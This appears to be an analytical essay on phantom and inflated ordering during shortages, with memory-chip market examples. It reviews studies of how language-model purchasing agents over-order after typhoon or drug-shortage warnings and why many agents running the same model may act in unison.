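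Suppose A and B each sell 50 units in a slack year, and the supplier will divide 80 units between them in the next shortage in proportion to those sales. If A cuts its prices and sells 60, its allocation rises from 40 to about 44. If B does the same, both get 40 again, and their price cuts have gained them no extra allocation. The rule still distorts sales, but it does so in the slack year, when the harm is smaller because the extra units come from capacity that would have stood idle. The supplier earns more, and whether the whole supply chain gains depends on how tight capacity is.

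A new buyer has no past sales. Wang (2026) reports in *Japanese distributor turns away new customers as DDR5 prices double* that a Japanese electronics distributor stopped taking new customers in November 2026 because it could not fully supply its existing ones. A new buyer there gets nothing, even if it inflates its order.

### Over-ordering without a rival

Some people place phantom orders even when a larger order cannot win them a larger share, so strategy alone does not explain the behavior. In the strict version of the beer game, no player had a rival for the supplier's stock, yet 22% ordered more than 25 times customer demand. *When Less Leads to More*, by Dogan and Sterman, gives that demand as four cases a week, so these players ordered more than 100.

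Sterman and Dogan (2015), in *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here*, looked for the decision rule behind these orders. Earlier research had fitted a simple ordering rule to beer-game players. They extended it so that a player could raise the target stock and order more when deliveries fell short. According to a conference abstract of the work, the data strongly supported the extended rule, especially for the players with the largest orders. According to the published abstract, 20% of participants behaved this way and earned less as a result. That figure probably differs from the share of players who placed very large orders because it counts a pattern of response instead.

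Lee and colleagues had argued that in the ordinary beer game, a large order after a jump in sales may reflect a reasonable forecast, because players do not know how demand will develop. In this experiment, demand of four cases a week was announced in advance, so the retailer had nothing to forecast. A player further up the chain might sensibly hold some extra beer in case the players below panic, but that cannot justify a hundred cases.

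Sterman and Dogan speculate that the stress of large incoming orders and late deliveries triggers the impulse to hoard. The experiment is much better evidence against a strategic motive than for stress, since some players may have lost track of the beer already on its way. Either way, switching to uniform allocation would remove the strategic reason to inflate orders, but a supplier could still receive wildly inflated orders from buyers whose deliveries were late. Reliable delivery dates might do more to reduce those buyers' over-ordering than a new allocation rule.

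### Double ordering of memory chips

Double ordering means placing the same order with several suppliers, keeping whichever goods arrive first and cancelling the rest. Each supplier sees a plausible order from a real customer but not the duplicates. Sterman and Dogan write that phantom ordering played a major role in the collapse of the technology bubble in 2001. Since then, inflated orders have been reported during two memory chip shortages.

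During the pandemic, people bought computers to work from home. Chipmakers built new production lines while their customers overbooked and stockpiled, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron work to block memory hoarding*. When demand for computers weakened, the customers used up their stockpiles instead of reordering. By the end of 2022 memory sales had dropped by almost a third, and chipmakers kept cutting production through 2023. Sterman describes a similar pattern in the beer game, where the brewery's extra output arrives just as players discover that they have far too much.

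AI data centres caused another memory shortage in 2025. In January 2026 Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were asking customers to name their own customers and disclose order volumes, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia. Samsung then had about six weeks' supply of DRAM, the working memory in computers, compared with the usual 10 to 12. In February Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, warned that orders might again exceed real needs. Zhao had seen five earlier upswings in memory, and double booking increased in each severe shortage, according to Thairath Online's *Memory Chip Market Enters Crisis Mode Amid Severe Shortage* (2026).

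Makers of cheap electronics were among the hardest hit. TrendForce estimated that DRAM rose from 2.5–3% to 6–7% of the cost of a television's parts. Zhao told investors that foundries were receiving fewer orders for cheap and mid-range phone processors because phone makers faced scarce memory and higher prices (Tom's Hardware, *Memory hoarding and skyrocketing prices hit entry level electronics demand*). He named overbooking as one factor in those prices, but nobody has published a figure for how much of the shortage it explains.

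By November 2026, only part of the memory chip market was recovering. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the head of the Taiwanese memory company Team Group expected the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027, with supply unlikely to catch up before late 2028. NAND flash, the chips that store files, was already heading for a surplus. Chinese cloud companies had cut their storage drive orders by more than American companies were increasing theirs, according to Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027 as Chinese cloud firms* (2026).

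Kwon (2026), in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*, gives three reasons for the Chinese cuts: trouble obtaining AI processors, slow income from AI services, and high stocks of drives already bought. Only the high stocks suggest earlier over-buying, and the companies may have needed even those drives until their plans shrank. Some Chinese companies also dropped DRAM orders, but North American buyers took the chips at once, which suggests that much of the demand for DRAM was real. The fall in sales in 2022 is therefore the clearer example of what happens when supply recovers, although weaker demand for computers caused part of it.

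Phantom orders may also prolong the next shortage. In *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, Cachon and Lariviere found that a rule that encourages inflated orders can lead a supplier to build more capacity than one that encourages honest orders, which would benefit buyers. But after 2022, according to Tom's Hardware, memory makers were wary of expanding because a factory takes years to build and the orders might be gone before it opens. By 2026 they were building again, but the new lines will add little before 2027 or 2028.

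### Is an inflated order a lie?

A firm that places an order is offering to buy goods, not directly claiming to need them. If it needs 50 units this month but orders 100, and would gladly take and pay for all of them, it may be hoarding but it hasn't told the supplier anything false. If it plans to cancel half the order, it is offering to buy goods it doesn't intend to buy, which is very close to a false promise. And if the supplier asks how many units the firm needs, as the memory makers now do, answering "100" is a lie.

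Buyers can defend inflated orders as an accepted bargaining move only if the supplier knows how much to discount them. If every buyer doubles its order and the supplier halves them all, nobody is misled. But two orders for 100 units each could come from buyers that need 100 or from buyers that need 50 and have doubled their orders. Lee and colleagues say that such orders can have "little or even negative" value as information. The memory makers probably wouldn't ask for lists of customers if they could work out the real need from the orders. The convention also harms a buyer that doesn't know about it, because that buyer receives 27 units instead of 40.

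A purchasing agent can check an order by asking whether its client would still want it if the supplier delivered everything and refused any cancellation. An order for 60 passes if the client forecasts a need for 40 to 60 and is willing to keep any surplus in stock, but an order for 100 fails if the client hopes the supplier will cut it to 50. Double ordering can also pass if the agent tells both suppliers that it will buy from only one and they agree to hold the goods on those terms.

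### What an honest agent can do when rivals inflate

Suppose an agent's client needs 50 units and a rival has ordered 100. The agent can order 50 and attach evidence of that need, such as recent sales, current stock and goods already on order. Purchasing software has these figures and can send them in a form the supplier can check. The evidence helps only if the supplier uses it when dividing the stock. Customer lists and sales records are often confidential, so the client should decide in advance what the agent may disclose.

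It can also offer a firm contract, which a rival that inflates its orders would be reluctant to match. Lee and colleagues describe a common form in which the buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. The buyer may change it by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, and then the order is binding. A buyer that needs 50 units but starts with 100 can cut its order only to 70 and then to about 60, so it must pay for about 10 units it does not want. An honest buyer gives up little by agreeing to these terms, unless its own demand collapses.

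In the memory market, firm contracts have mostly helped large buyers. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) reports that AI and cloud companies have signed three- to five-year agreements covering up to 70% of manufacturers' capacity. Small firms that cannot commit for that long have to compete for the rest. The contracts also may not hold. An analyst quoted in The Star's *AI rewrites the rules of memory chip sales* (2026) called them "mutual hostage-taking", and The Korea Times (2026) reported in May that the industry was still asking how to stop customers from cancelling.

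The agent can also ask the supplier to divide the stock by a different rule. A buyer with a long sales record could propose dividing it by past sales, while a small or new buyer would do better with equal shares. The supplier has a reason to agree, because either rule would make current orders more informative. But one small customer is unlikely to change a supplier's policy during a shortage, so the agent should ask while goods are still plentiful.

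All of these can fail. A supplier that divides stock in proportion to orders, checks nothing and lets buyers cancel for free will give the honest client 27 units, leaving it 23 short instead of 10. If the good is a medicine, patients suffer for the agent's honesty, and they never agreed to that. Matching the rival's order of 100 would recover the missing 13 units, all from the buyer that inflated first, so with only two buyers it looks a lot like self-defence.

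Matching an inflated order looks less like self-defence in a larger market. Suppose ten buyers need 50 units each, the supplier has 400 to divide in proportion to orders, and one buyer orders 100. Each honest buyer gets about 36. If the agent also orders 100, its client gets about 67, which is 30 more. Only 6 of those extra units come from the buyer that inflated first, and the other 24 come from the eight buyers that ordered honestly. The client also ends up with 17 units more than it needs, and the supplier, which has done nothing dishonest, has a less accurate picture of demand.

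That answers the claim of self-defence, but the client still faces a shortage. An agent that will not inflate orders should warn its client early about the likely shortfall and give the price of each honest way to reduce it, such as a binding contract, a second supplier or a substitute product. If the client then decides it wants 100 units and will take and pay for every one, the agent can order 100 without deceiving anyone. Whether the client should have that many while others go short is a separate question.

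## How language-model buyers react to warnings of a shortage

A language model can act on a written warning that a fixed ordering formula would ignore, which is a good reason to let one place orders. But in the most direct test so far, from November 2026, three of four models reacted to a typhoon warning by ordering about two to four times as much extra stock as the risk justified.

### A proportionate reaction

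To call a reaction excessive, one first needs a measure of a sensible one. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, used the supply that a buyer can expect to lose:

extra stock = probability of closure × days closed × daily demand

If a port has a 50% chance of closing for three days and an importer that relies on it sells 4 units a day, the expected shortfall is 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 units. An importer with a stock target of 20 units would raise the target to 26, buy the 6 extra units once, and then go back to replacing what it sells. An agent that adds 6 units to every daily order while the warning lasts will have bought 30 extra units after five days.

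The amount of extra stock also changes with the forecast. It rises to 8.4 units at 70% and falls to 3.6 at 30%. If the forecast falls to 30%, an importer that has already bought 6 extra units should order less than usual for a while.

Joo and colleagues tested this yardstick in a version of the beer game with a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory, with a port between the factory and the importer. Customers buy between 0 and 8 units a day, and goods arrive four days after they are ordered. Each unit in stock costs 0.5 a day, and each unit of unfilled demand costs 1.

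On day 11, all four companies receive a warning that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port for about three days from day 17. On day 15 the forecast rises to 70% or falls to 30%, and on day 16 the port authority announces whether the port will close. Only goods the importer orders on day 11 or 12 can arrive before the closure. The 50% is based on shipping records, in which traffic fell sharply in 46% of the 1,501 cases where a storm passed within 400 km of a port.

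Before testing any language model, Joo and colleagues ran the chain with the order-up-to rule on 1,000 random sequences of customer demand ("demand paths"). Without a warning, a closure raised the chain's total cost over 40 days from about 594 to 709. The port closes half the time, so the typhoon's expected cost is half the difference, or about 58.

The best response was to hold less extra stock than the expected loss. When only the importer held extra stock, holding half the expected loss (3 units under the 50% warning) saved 6.3 per run on average. Holding the full 6 units roughly broke even, and holding four times that amount lost 111. Even the best response saved only about 1% of the chain's costs, far less than a large overreaction lost.

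Extra stock has costs even when the port closes, which limits how much the full amount saves. In runs where the forecast rose to 70% and the port then closed, the full amount cut the cost of unfilled orders by 41.9. But it added 16.0 in storage costs and 13.4 in costs at the factory, which could not fill the importer's larger orders at once. That left a saving of 12.5, compared with 16.5 for half the amount. When the port stayed open after the same forecast, the full amount cost the chain an extra 18.

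Joo and colleagues tried giving all four companies extra stock, and this raised costs at every amount they tested. When each company held the full amount, the chain lost 63, slightly more than the typhoon's expected cost. The retailer and wholesaler drew stock out of the importer just before the port closed, when the importer most needed it.

These results depend on the costs. Joo and colleagues tried eight other settings, and the best amount was always a quarter or half of the expected loss. But the full amount was also worthwhile when they doubled the cost of an unfilled order, lengthened shipping or slowed the port's recovery. For a medicine, where going without does far more harm than holding a spare, a proportionate reaction could be much larger than 3 units.

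### Four models under the same warning

Joo and colleagues then replaced the order-up-to rule with language models, two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5) and two from OpenAI (GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol). In each chain, one model ran all four companies as separate agents that could not see each other's stock. Each day, an agent read its stock, unfilled orders, goods on the way, past orders and any notices, then placed an order and gave a one-sentence reason. Its goal was to minimize the total cost for the whole chain. All the models ran at low reasoning effort on 10 of the demand paths.

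In the table, extra orders are how many more units a chain ordered over days 11 to 15 when the forecast rose to 70% than the same chain ordered without a warning. The totals include all four companies' orders, so one unit can count several times as the request for it passes up the chain. The third column is each model's extra orders divided by 14.0, the number of extra units ordered by the order-up-to chain with the full 6-unit reaction at the importer. The added cost is an average over all outcomes, weighted by probability.

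| Model | Extra units ordered | Relative to the reference | Added cost of the warning | Panic ratio | Demand paths with higher cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | 0.89 | 17.0 | 0.62 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | 1.84 | 26.3 | 0.95 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | 3.34 | 61.9 | 2.25 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | 2.36 | 169.4 | 6.15 | 10 of 10 |

The *panic ratio* compares the harm from the reaction with the harm from the storm:

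panic ratio = added cost of the warning ÷ typhoon's expected cost to a well-run chain

A ratio above 1 means that reacting to the warning cost more than the typhoon would have cost the well-run chain, which is the order-up-to chain that gets no warning. The typhoon's expected cost was unusually low on these 10 demand paths, at 27.6 compared with 58 across all 1,000 paths, and this raises the ratios. Using 58, they fall to 0.29 for Terra, 0.46 for Sol, 1.07 for Opus and 2.93 for Sonnet, so only Sonnet stays well above 1.

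On average, none of the four chains gained from the warning, even in runs where the port closed and extra stock could have helped. Those runs accounted for more than half of the loss for both Opus and Sonnet. False alarms caused 83% of Terra's loss and 90% of Sol's.

### What the agents got wrong

Opus mainly bought too much. Under the first warning, its chain ordered 37 extra units in four days, compared with 12 for the reference chain. These orders could not be cancelled when the forecast improved on day 15, falling to 30%. The reference chain then ordered about 2 units fewer than usual to shed some of its extra stock, but Opus ordered 1.6 more than usual and Sonnet 5.4 more. After a false alarm, the four language-model chains carried between 1.3 and 3.8 times the reference chain's surplus stock for the next 12 days.

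Some of the extra orders came from the wrong companies. The port does not supply the retailer or the wholesaler directly, and neither ordered anything extra in the reference chain. Together they ordered 15.7 extra units in the Opus chain, 12.4 in the Sonnet chain, 7.7 in the Sol chain and 1.7 in the Terra chain. One Sonnet retailer explained that a possible closure "argues for ordering slightly above the mean demand of 4". That order was a mistake given the agents' instructions to minimize the cost of the whole chain, though a retailer acting only for itself could defend it because the companies above it might run out.

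The timing of the extra orders also mattered. On days 11 and 12, when the importer's purchases could still get through the port, Terra placed 51% of its extra orders and Sonnet placed only 27%. From day 16 to day 19, when the closure was certain or under way, the Sonnet chain ordered 31 units more than it did in the same closure without a warning, while the other three chains ordered less. None of the importer's share of these orders could arrive before the port reopened, and the port then released at most 5 units a day while it cleared the backlog.

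Sonnet also failed to account properly for its supply line, the goods it had ordered but not yet received. Joo and colleagues measured this by estimating how much an agent's order changed with its stock and with the goods on the way. If 10 more units in stock lead an agent to order 2 fewer, but 10 more units on the way lead it to order only 1 fewer, it counts half of its supply line. By this measure, Terra counted 69% to 90%, depending on the company, Opus 52% to 84% and Sol 47% to 80%. The people in Sterman's original beer-game experiment counted 34%. Sonnet counted 27% as importer and 13% as wholesaler, and as retailer and factory it ordered more when more was on the way.

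The agents had the information they needed to avoid this, because every prompt listed the goods that the company had ordered but not yet received. But the prompts did not give the total of those goods plus stock, minus unfilled orders. Giving the agents that total would be a simple way to test whether the missing arithmetic causes the loss, but Joo and colleagues have not yet tried it.

The amount of extra stock explains Opus's loss fairly well but not Sonnet's. Joo and colleagues gave the order-up-to chain buffers large enough to match each model's extra orders, either at the importer alone or at all four companies. With buffers matched to Opus, that chain lost 42 to 73, close to the 62 that Opus lost. With buffers matched to Sonnet, it lost only 23 to 37, while Sonnet lost 169. Much of the difference came from a shortage that the Sonnet agents created themselves. In runs where the forecast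 rose and the port closed, the wholesaler kept drawing stock from an importer that could not replace it, and the importer's unfilled orders tripled.

A firm that judged its agents by the bullwhip ratio would have missed most of this. In normal weather, all four models had average ratios below 1 at every company, which suggests steady ordering. Yet the Opus chain cost 44% more to run than the order-up-to chain, and the Sonnet chain cost 77% more. Opus's average ratios stayed below 1 even when the forecast rose and the port closed. In the same runs, the order-up-to importer with the full 6-unit reaction had a ratio of 1.38, and its chain saved money. Buying ahead once, in the right place, raises the ratio because it makes orders swing, but constantly holding too much stock does not.

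### How firm these results are

Ten demand paths are enough to detect a large loss but not a small one. Opus and Sonnet lost money from the warning on all ten, a result that would occur about twice in a thousand tries if the warning made no difference. The losses of Terra and Sol do not differ reliably from zero. Terra's average loss was 17, but the warning raised its costs on five paths and did not raise them on the other five.

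The evidence that Sol over-ordered is stronger than the evidence for its loss. Sol ordered more than the reference chain on all 10 paths and did significantly worse than the best order-up-to response. Terra's result did not differ significantly from that response, and Terra is the only one of the four models that the study does not show overreacting.

These results come from one prompt, one typhoon and a low reasoning effort. More reasoning might help, but there is little evidence here. Opus produced nearly three times as much reasoning per reply as Terra and lost more, but they are different models. Joo and colleagues also mention an earlier test where models read hurricane forecasts and often set a lower alert level for a port than the situation required. They suggest that the task explains the difference, since a single answer about an alert level can be wrong only once, while an agent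 that orders every day can add a little extra each time.

As in Sterman's stricter beer game, no buyer in the simulated chain has a rival, so competition for scarce stock cannot justify the over-ordering. For the same reason, the panic ratio covers only costs inside the chain and would leave out any shortages that an agent's stockpiling caused for another firm's customers.

### Early alerts about drug shortages

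A warning about a shortage can help cause the shortage. *ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a simulated market for essential drugs. Language models play the manufacturers, a group of hospitals that buys jointly, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can issue public alerts. Each round represents three months. Manufacturers sometimes lose part of their capacity, and the others can pay to expand theirs, which takes one round.

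Cui and colleagues compared two policies for FDA shortage alerts. Under the reactive policy, the FDA issues an alert only after it has confirmed a shortage. Under the proactive policy, it also warns of possible shortages when it sees early signs. Early alerts raised the buyer's stockpiling from 7.7% to 16.9%, while total supply hardly changed. These percentages are probably shares of a quarter's patient demand. If so, the stockpile grew from about one week's supply to about two.

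The two sides of the market responded differently because they faced different risks. A manufacturer that expands loses money if the shortage never comes, and most held back because the early alerts left future demand uncertain. A buyer that stockpiles unnecessarily loses much less. Holding a spare unit for a quarter costs 0.1, while failing to supply a patient costs 1.1. If that 1.1 is the whole loss, then under the p × L rule a spare is worth holding once the chance of needing it passes about 9%. The buyer's stockpiling may therefore have been a reasonable response to its instructions, unlike the Sonnet importer's orders during the closure.

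Shortages lasted longer when there were no alerts at all. Cui and colleagues also used GPT-4o to simulate 11 past shortages that began when a manufacturer stopped making a drug. With alerts, the simulated shortages lasted 4.5% longer on average than the real ones. Without alerts, they lasted 19.1% longer, or a little over one extra quarter for a typical six-quarter shortage. The buyer noticed the missing deliveries and stockpiled anyway, and manufacturers became more cautious about expanding because they had no public signal they could trust.

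These two findings are less certain than the typhoon results. The early-alert comparison used 40 other shortages with no stated cause, and with GPT-4o the simulated versions ended about 35% sooner than the real ones. The choice of model also mattered more than the alerts did. With alerts on, the 11 discontinuation cases ended 36% too soon when Gemini 2.5 Flash played all the roles and 19% too late when DeepSeek V3.2 did. That gap is much wider than the difference alerts made with GPT-4o.

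Another limitation is that the simulator defines a shortage as orders minus supply, counting orders for the stockpile. A buyer filling its storeroom can therefore prolong a "shortage" after every patient has been treated. The simulator also treats all the hospitals as a single buyer, so it cannot show one hospital's stockpile leaving another's patients without the drug. The simulation is better evidence about why buyers and manufacturers react differently to an alert than about how many patients an alert would help or harm.

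### The dilemma for whoever issues the warning

An agency that foresees a possible shortage takes a risk whether it warns early or late. An early alert may prompt buyers to protect themselves, which they can do cheaply, without prompting manufacturers to act. If the agency waits, buyers learn of the problem from missing deliveries and manufacturers have less time to add capacity.

Waiting for a better forecast leaves less time to prepare. In the typhoon test, the warning on day 11 was no better than a coin toss, but it was the only one early enough for the importer to build up stock. The forecast on day 15 was right 70% of the time, but it could only help companies to stop buying. A first warning on day 13 would have come too late for any new order by the importer to arrive before the closure, and it would still have given agents a reason to over-order.

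More precise numbers are not enough either. The typhoon notices gave a probability, a likely start and a likely length. The agents also knew daily demand, so they had everything the yardstick needs, but three of the four models still over-ordered. A notice could also state who should act and by how much. For this chain, it might advise importers supplied through the port to add at most one day's stock, and wholesalers and retailers to order as usual. One public notice with both instructions would probably work better than separate private ones, because a retailer could see that the wholesaler had received the same advice. Cui and colleagues suggest testing separate messages for manufacturers and buyers, but nobody has yet shown that language-model agents would follow such advice.

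The firm that runs the agent also decides which notices the agent sees. In the simulation, a firm using Opus or Sonnet would have saved money by withholding the typhoon warning from its agents. Withholding warnings is a poor long-term policy for a firm that wants to prepare for storms, but the result shows that giving an agent more information helps only if the agent can use it. A firm can test this by running its agents with and without a warning before connecting them to a live feed.

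### Supply-line neglect without a warning

Agents also neglect their supply lines when nothing alarming is happening. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models (DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5) in the ordinary beer game. Customer demand again varied between 0 and 8 units, and each agent tried to minimize its own costs. Some teams used one model throughout, and others combined one stronger reasoning model with three weaker ones. Each team played 32 games of 20 rounds.

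Jiang and colleagues estimated how an agent's order depended on its stock, its outstanding orders, recent deliveries, the orders it received and time. An agent that fully accounts for its outstanding orders cuts its next order by the same amount for each unit on order as for each unit in stock. In all 24 combinations of team, model family and information, the agents gave less weight to units on order than to units in stock (p < 0.001 for each combination). The result held even when every agent could see the stock and unfilled orders of all four companies.

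Jiang and colleagues report only significance levels, so this evidence shows the direction of the error but not its size. An agent that counts 90% of its supply line and one that counts 10% could both produce a significant result. The typhoon study is more informative about size, since it found that recent models range from counting most of the supply line to counting almost none of it.

The two studies also differ on how steadily language models order in normal conditions. In Jiang and colleagues' games, orders swung more widely at each step from retailer to factory, while all four models in the typhoon study smoothed demand when there was no warning. Newer models may be steadier, but the typhoon agents were also trying to minimize the whole chain's cost. An agent that minimizes only its own cost has less reason to avoid sending its supplier a sudden large order.

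Jiang and colleagues' mixed teams suggest that the value of a stronger model depends on whether the goal is to lower one company's costs or the whole chain's. Putting one stronger model at the wholesaler, distributor or factory lowered that company's costs but raised its trading partners' costs by more, so the chain's total rose. When all four companies used the stronger model, the total fell from 751 to 487 with DeepSeek and from 642 to 567 with GPT. Letting the agents see each other's stock reduced it further, to a little over 400 in both cases.

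Other AI systems can also neglect the supply line. Jiang and colleagues tested two that had been trained on the game by reinforcement learning (repeated trial and error guided by a reward). Both undercounted goods on the way, while a simple formula that subtracted incoming shipments from its target did not.

### Why Alibaba's automated buyers stayed calmer

The best-known evidence in favour of automated buyers comes from the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared the company's human buyers with a reinforcement-learning system whose orders nobody could override. The system kept less stock but ran out less often. During Covid-19 lockdowns the human buyers panic-bought, and the system could reduce panic buying because it detected changes in suppliers' behaviour.

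The trials began in April 2020 at Alibaba's Freshippo supermarkets in Shanghai and ran from August 2020 to November 2021 at its online store Tmall Mart, according to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*. The products that people managed sold out more often even though their orders were larger, because a larger order takes longer to arrive during a major disruption. Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, gave the example of a doubled order that takes 30% longer and arrives 20% short.

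Suppose a shop sells 10 units a day and has 100 left, enough for 10 days. An order for 100 would normally arrive in full on day 10, just in time. If the buyer panics and orders 200, by Xin's figures 160 units arrive on day 13. The shop has nothing to sell for three days and then has far more than it needs. A system that has learned this pattern will avoid very large orders for its client's sake, which also benefits other buyers.

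Yet the study provides the least evidence about the goods that people panic-buy. The algorithms did best with slow-moving items such as toilet brushes, while Xin's example of a fast-moving item was toilet paper. Human buyers continued to handle the top sellers, frequently promoted products and contact with suppliers, who sometimes share inside information that models don't receive. Three of the four researchers worked for Alibaba, which had an interest in the result. Still, the study tested the algorithms with real goods and real suppliers during a real disruption, unlike the typhoon study and ShortageSim.

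Alibaba's current system shows more clearly how a purpose-built buyer differs from a general language model, which in the typhoon test had one prompt and no practice. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that has managed restocking since October 2025 for every product that Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall site, over a million combinations of product and warehouse. The network sets only the target stock level, and a fixed order-up-to formula accounts for goods already on order. The network learns by replaying 90-day sales histories of tens of thousands of products, with penalties for running out and for letting stock sit too long.

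The fixed formula matters at least as much as the training. In one of Alibaba's offline tests, Xie and colleagues removed the formula and a second constraint that ties larger orders to higher past and forecast demand. Without them, the same learning method increased the share of days that products were out of stock by 10 percentage points and kept goods in the warehouse about six days longer. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning alone does not teach a system to count orders it has placed but not yet received.

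But the formula does not limit the target, so the system will over-order if the network sets the target too high. The system also uses only the data its designers chose, such as sales, promotions and social media trends, so a port notice affects its orders only if someone has built in a way to use it. Its training assumes fixed delivery times, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that such a system may keep too little stock when delivery times vary widely, as they did in the lockdowns. Their results come from ordinary trading periods in 2024 and 2025, so the evidence that Alibaba's software orders steadily in a crisis still comes from the earlier system.

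No published study has tested a system like Alibaba's and a language model on the same warning. The nearest comparison is in the typhoon test, where the order-up-to rule with half the expected loss at the importer did significantly better than Sol, Opus and Sonnet. The rule had some advantage because people had already read the notice, entered the probability and length of the closure, and decided that only the importer should stock up. The language models had to do all of this themselves, and most of their mistakes came from that work or from the simple addition that followed.

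## When many buyers use the same model

Human shoppers read different news, worry about different things and reach the shop at different times, which gives a crowd some protection against its own mistakes. Purchasing agents that run on the same language model lack much of this variety. If one of them overreacts to a warning, as Sonnet did in the typhoon test, thousands of others may do the same within a minute. They may also all keep buying normally when people would panic.

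### One threshold or many

Suppose a region has 200,000 households, and its shops hold 60,000 spare packs of some essential good. Each household buys one spare if the risk of going without exceeds its own alarm threshold, the break-even risk from the p × L rule. Households differ in how much they would suffer from a week without the good, so their thresholds range evenly from 1% to 21%. A warning that puts the risk at w% then leads this share of them to buy:

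share buying = (w − 1) ÷ 20

Of 200,000 households, a quarter respond to a 6% warning by buying. They take 50,000 packs, and stocks don't run out. If every household instead uses the same agent with a 5% threshold, all 200,000 order a spare pack and 140,000 of the orders fail.

| Warning | Spares wanted, varied thresholds | Spares wanted, one 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 30,000 | 0 |
| 6% | 50,000 | 200,000 |
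| 8% | 70,000 | 200,000 |

At 4% the result reverses, because the single agent buys nothing. This makes little difference with 60,000 spares in the shops, but with only 20,000, the varied households would empty the shelves and the single agent would prevent that.

Varied thresholds also give shops more notice. Each extra percentage point of risk brings in 10,000 more buyers, so a manager can see demand building. If all the buyers use the same agent, sales look normal until the risk passes 5%, and then everyone orders at once.

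The agent can cause trouble even with few users. If one household in 15 uses it and the rest decide for themselves, a 6% warning is already enough for all 60,000 spares to sell out.

### Where the similarity comes from

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) predicts that a small number of similar models will power many agents, because only well-funded developers can afford to train the most capable ones. Agents with different names and owners may then have the same faults. Default instructions can make them even more alike. If a provider tells every agent to keep "a sensible reserve" of household goods, the model will probably interpret that phrase similarly for every client who keeps the default.

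Shared news feeds matter because averaging over many buyers removes only the errors they don't share. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this with a standard formula:

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

Here σ² is the variance of one agent's error, N is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors. The first term shrinks as agents are added, but the second doesn't. If ρ is zero, the errors of 200,000 buyers almost cancel out. If ρ is 0.5, half of the variance remains no matter how many buyers there are.

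Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios and looked at the part of each trade that the gap between price and true value did not explain. About half of a single model's variance in this unexplained part would remain even in a very large group. Pairs of more capable models traded more alike, but sharing a provider made no significant difference. The evidence is limited because it covers only 21 pairs of models, but it suggests that households using agents from several companies may behave less differently than one would expect.

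When many agents quickly make the same error, people have little time to correct it. Hammond and colleagues give the example of May 6, 2010, when US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Researchers later concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Programs with similar strategies that read the same signal can all try to sell at once, faster than their supervisors can react. Groceries sell more slowly than shares, but agents that check a news feed every minute could still buy everything in a warehouse before its manager sees the sales figures.

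### Which products shopping agents choose

The closest evidence from shopping concerns the choice of product. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight real Amazon listings at a time, in two rows of four. The agent had to pick one item that would suit a typical person. The team ran this test 1,000 times in each of eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, and shuffled the products' positions each time.

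If the agents had chosen at random, each product would have received 12.5% of the purchases. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Two brands of stapler received no purchases. Good advice would produce some concentration, since the best watch for a typical person should sell well. But a shop that had stocked for buyers with varied tastes would run out of the favourite while other watches sat on the shelf.

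The favourites also changed when the model did. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. With the same products on sale, one Fitbit watch's share fell by about 25 percentage points, and the most popular toilet paper changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. To a shop, such an update would look like a sudden craze, and if the shop had ordered stock based on last month's sales, it would run short of the new favourite.

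Shuffling the products may have understated the concentration, because a real shop might show every agent the same page. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to select it. Agents that reason for longer may be less sensitive to position. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that position mattered mostly at lower reasoning effort, and Allouah and colleagues did not include reasoning models.

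This experiment tests which product agents choose, not how they behave in a shortage. Each agent bought one item, nothing ran out, and no agent could buy ahead of need. Some listings carried an "Only X Remaining" tag, which had no clear effect on two of the models and made Gemini slightly less likely to choose the tagged product. That is mildly reassuring about agents' resistance to sales tricks, but a tag on one of eight similar products is very different from a warning that all eight may run out.

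### Can agents keep out of each other's way?

Buyers in a shortage would often do better to spread out across different brands, shops or days. Language models have trouble doing this. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 models to name things such as a city or a letter of the alphabet. When players were rewarded for matching each other, copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time and people 31%. When players were rewarded for differing, the copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy changed its written reasoning but hardly changed its success.

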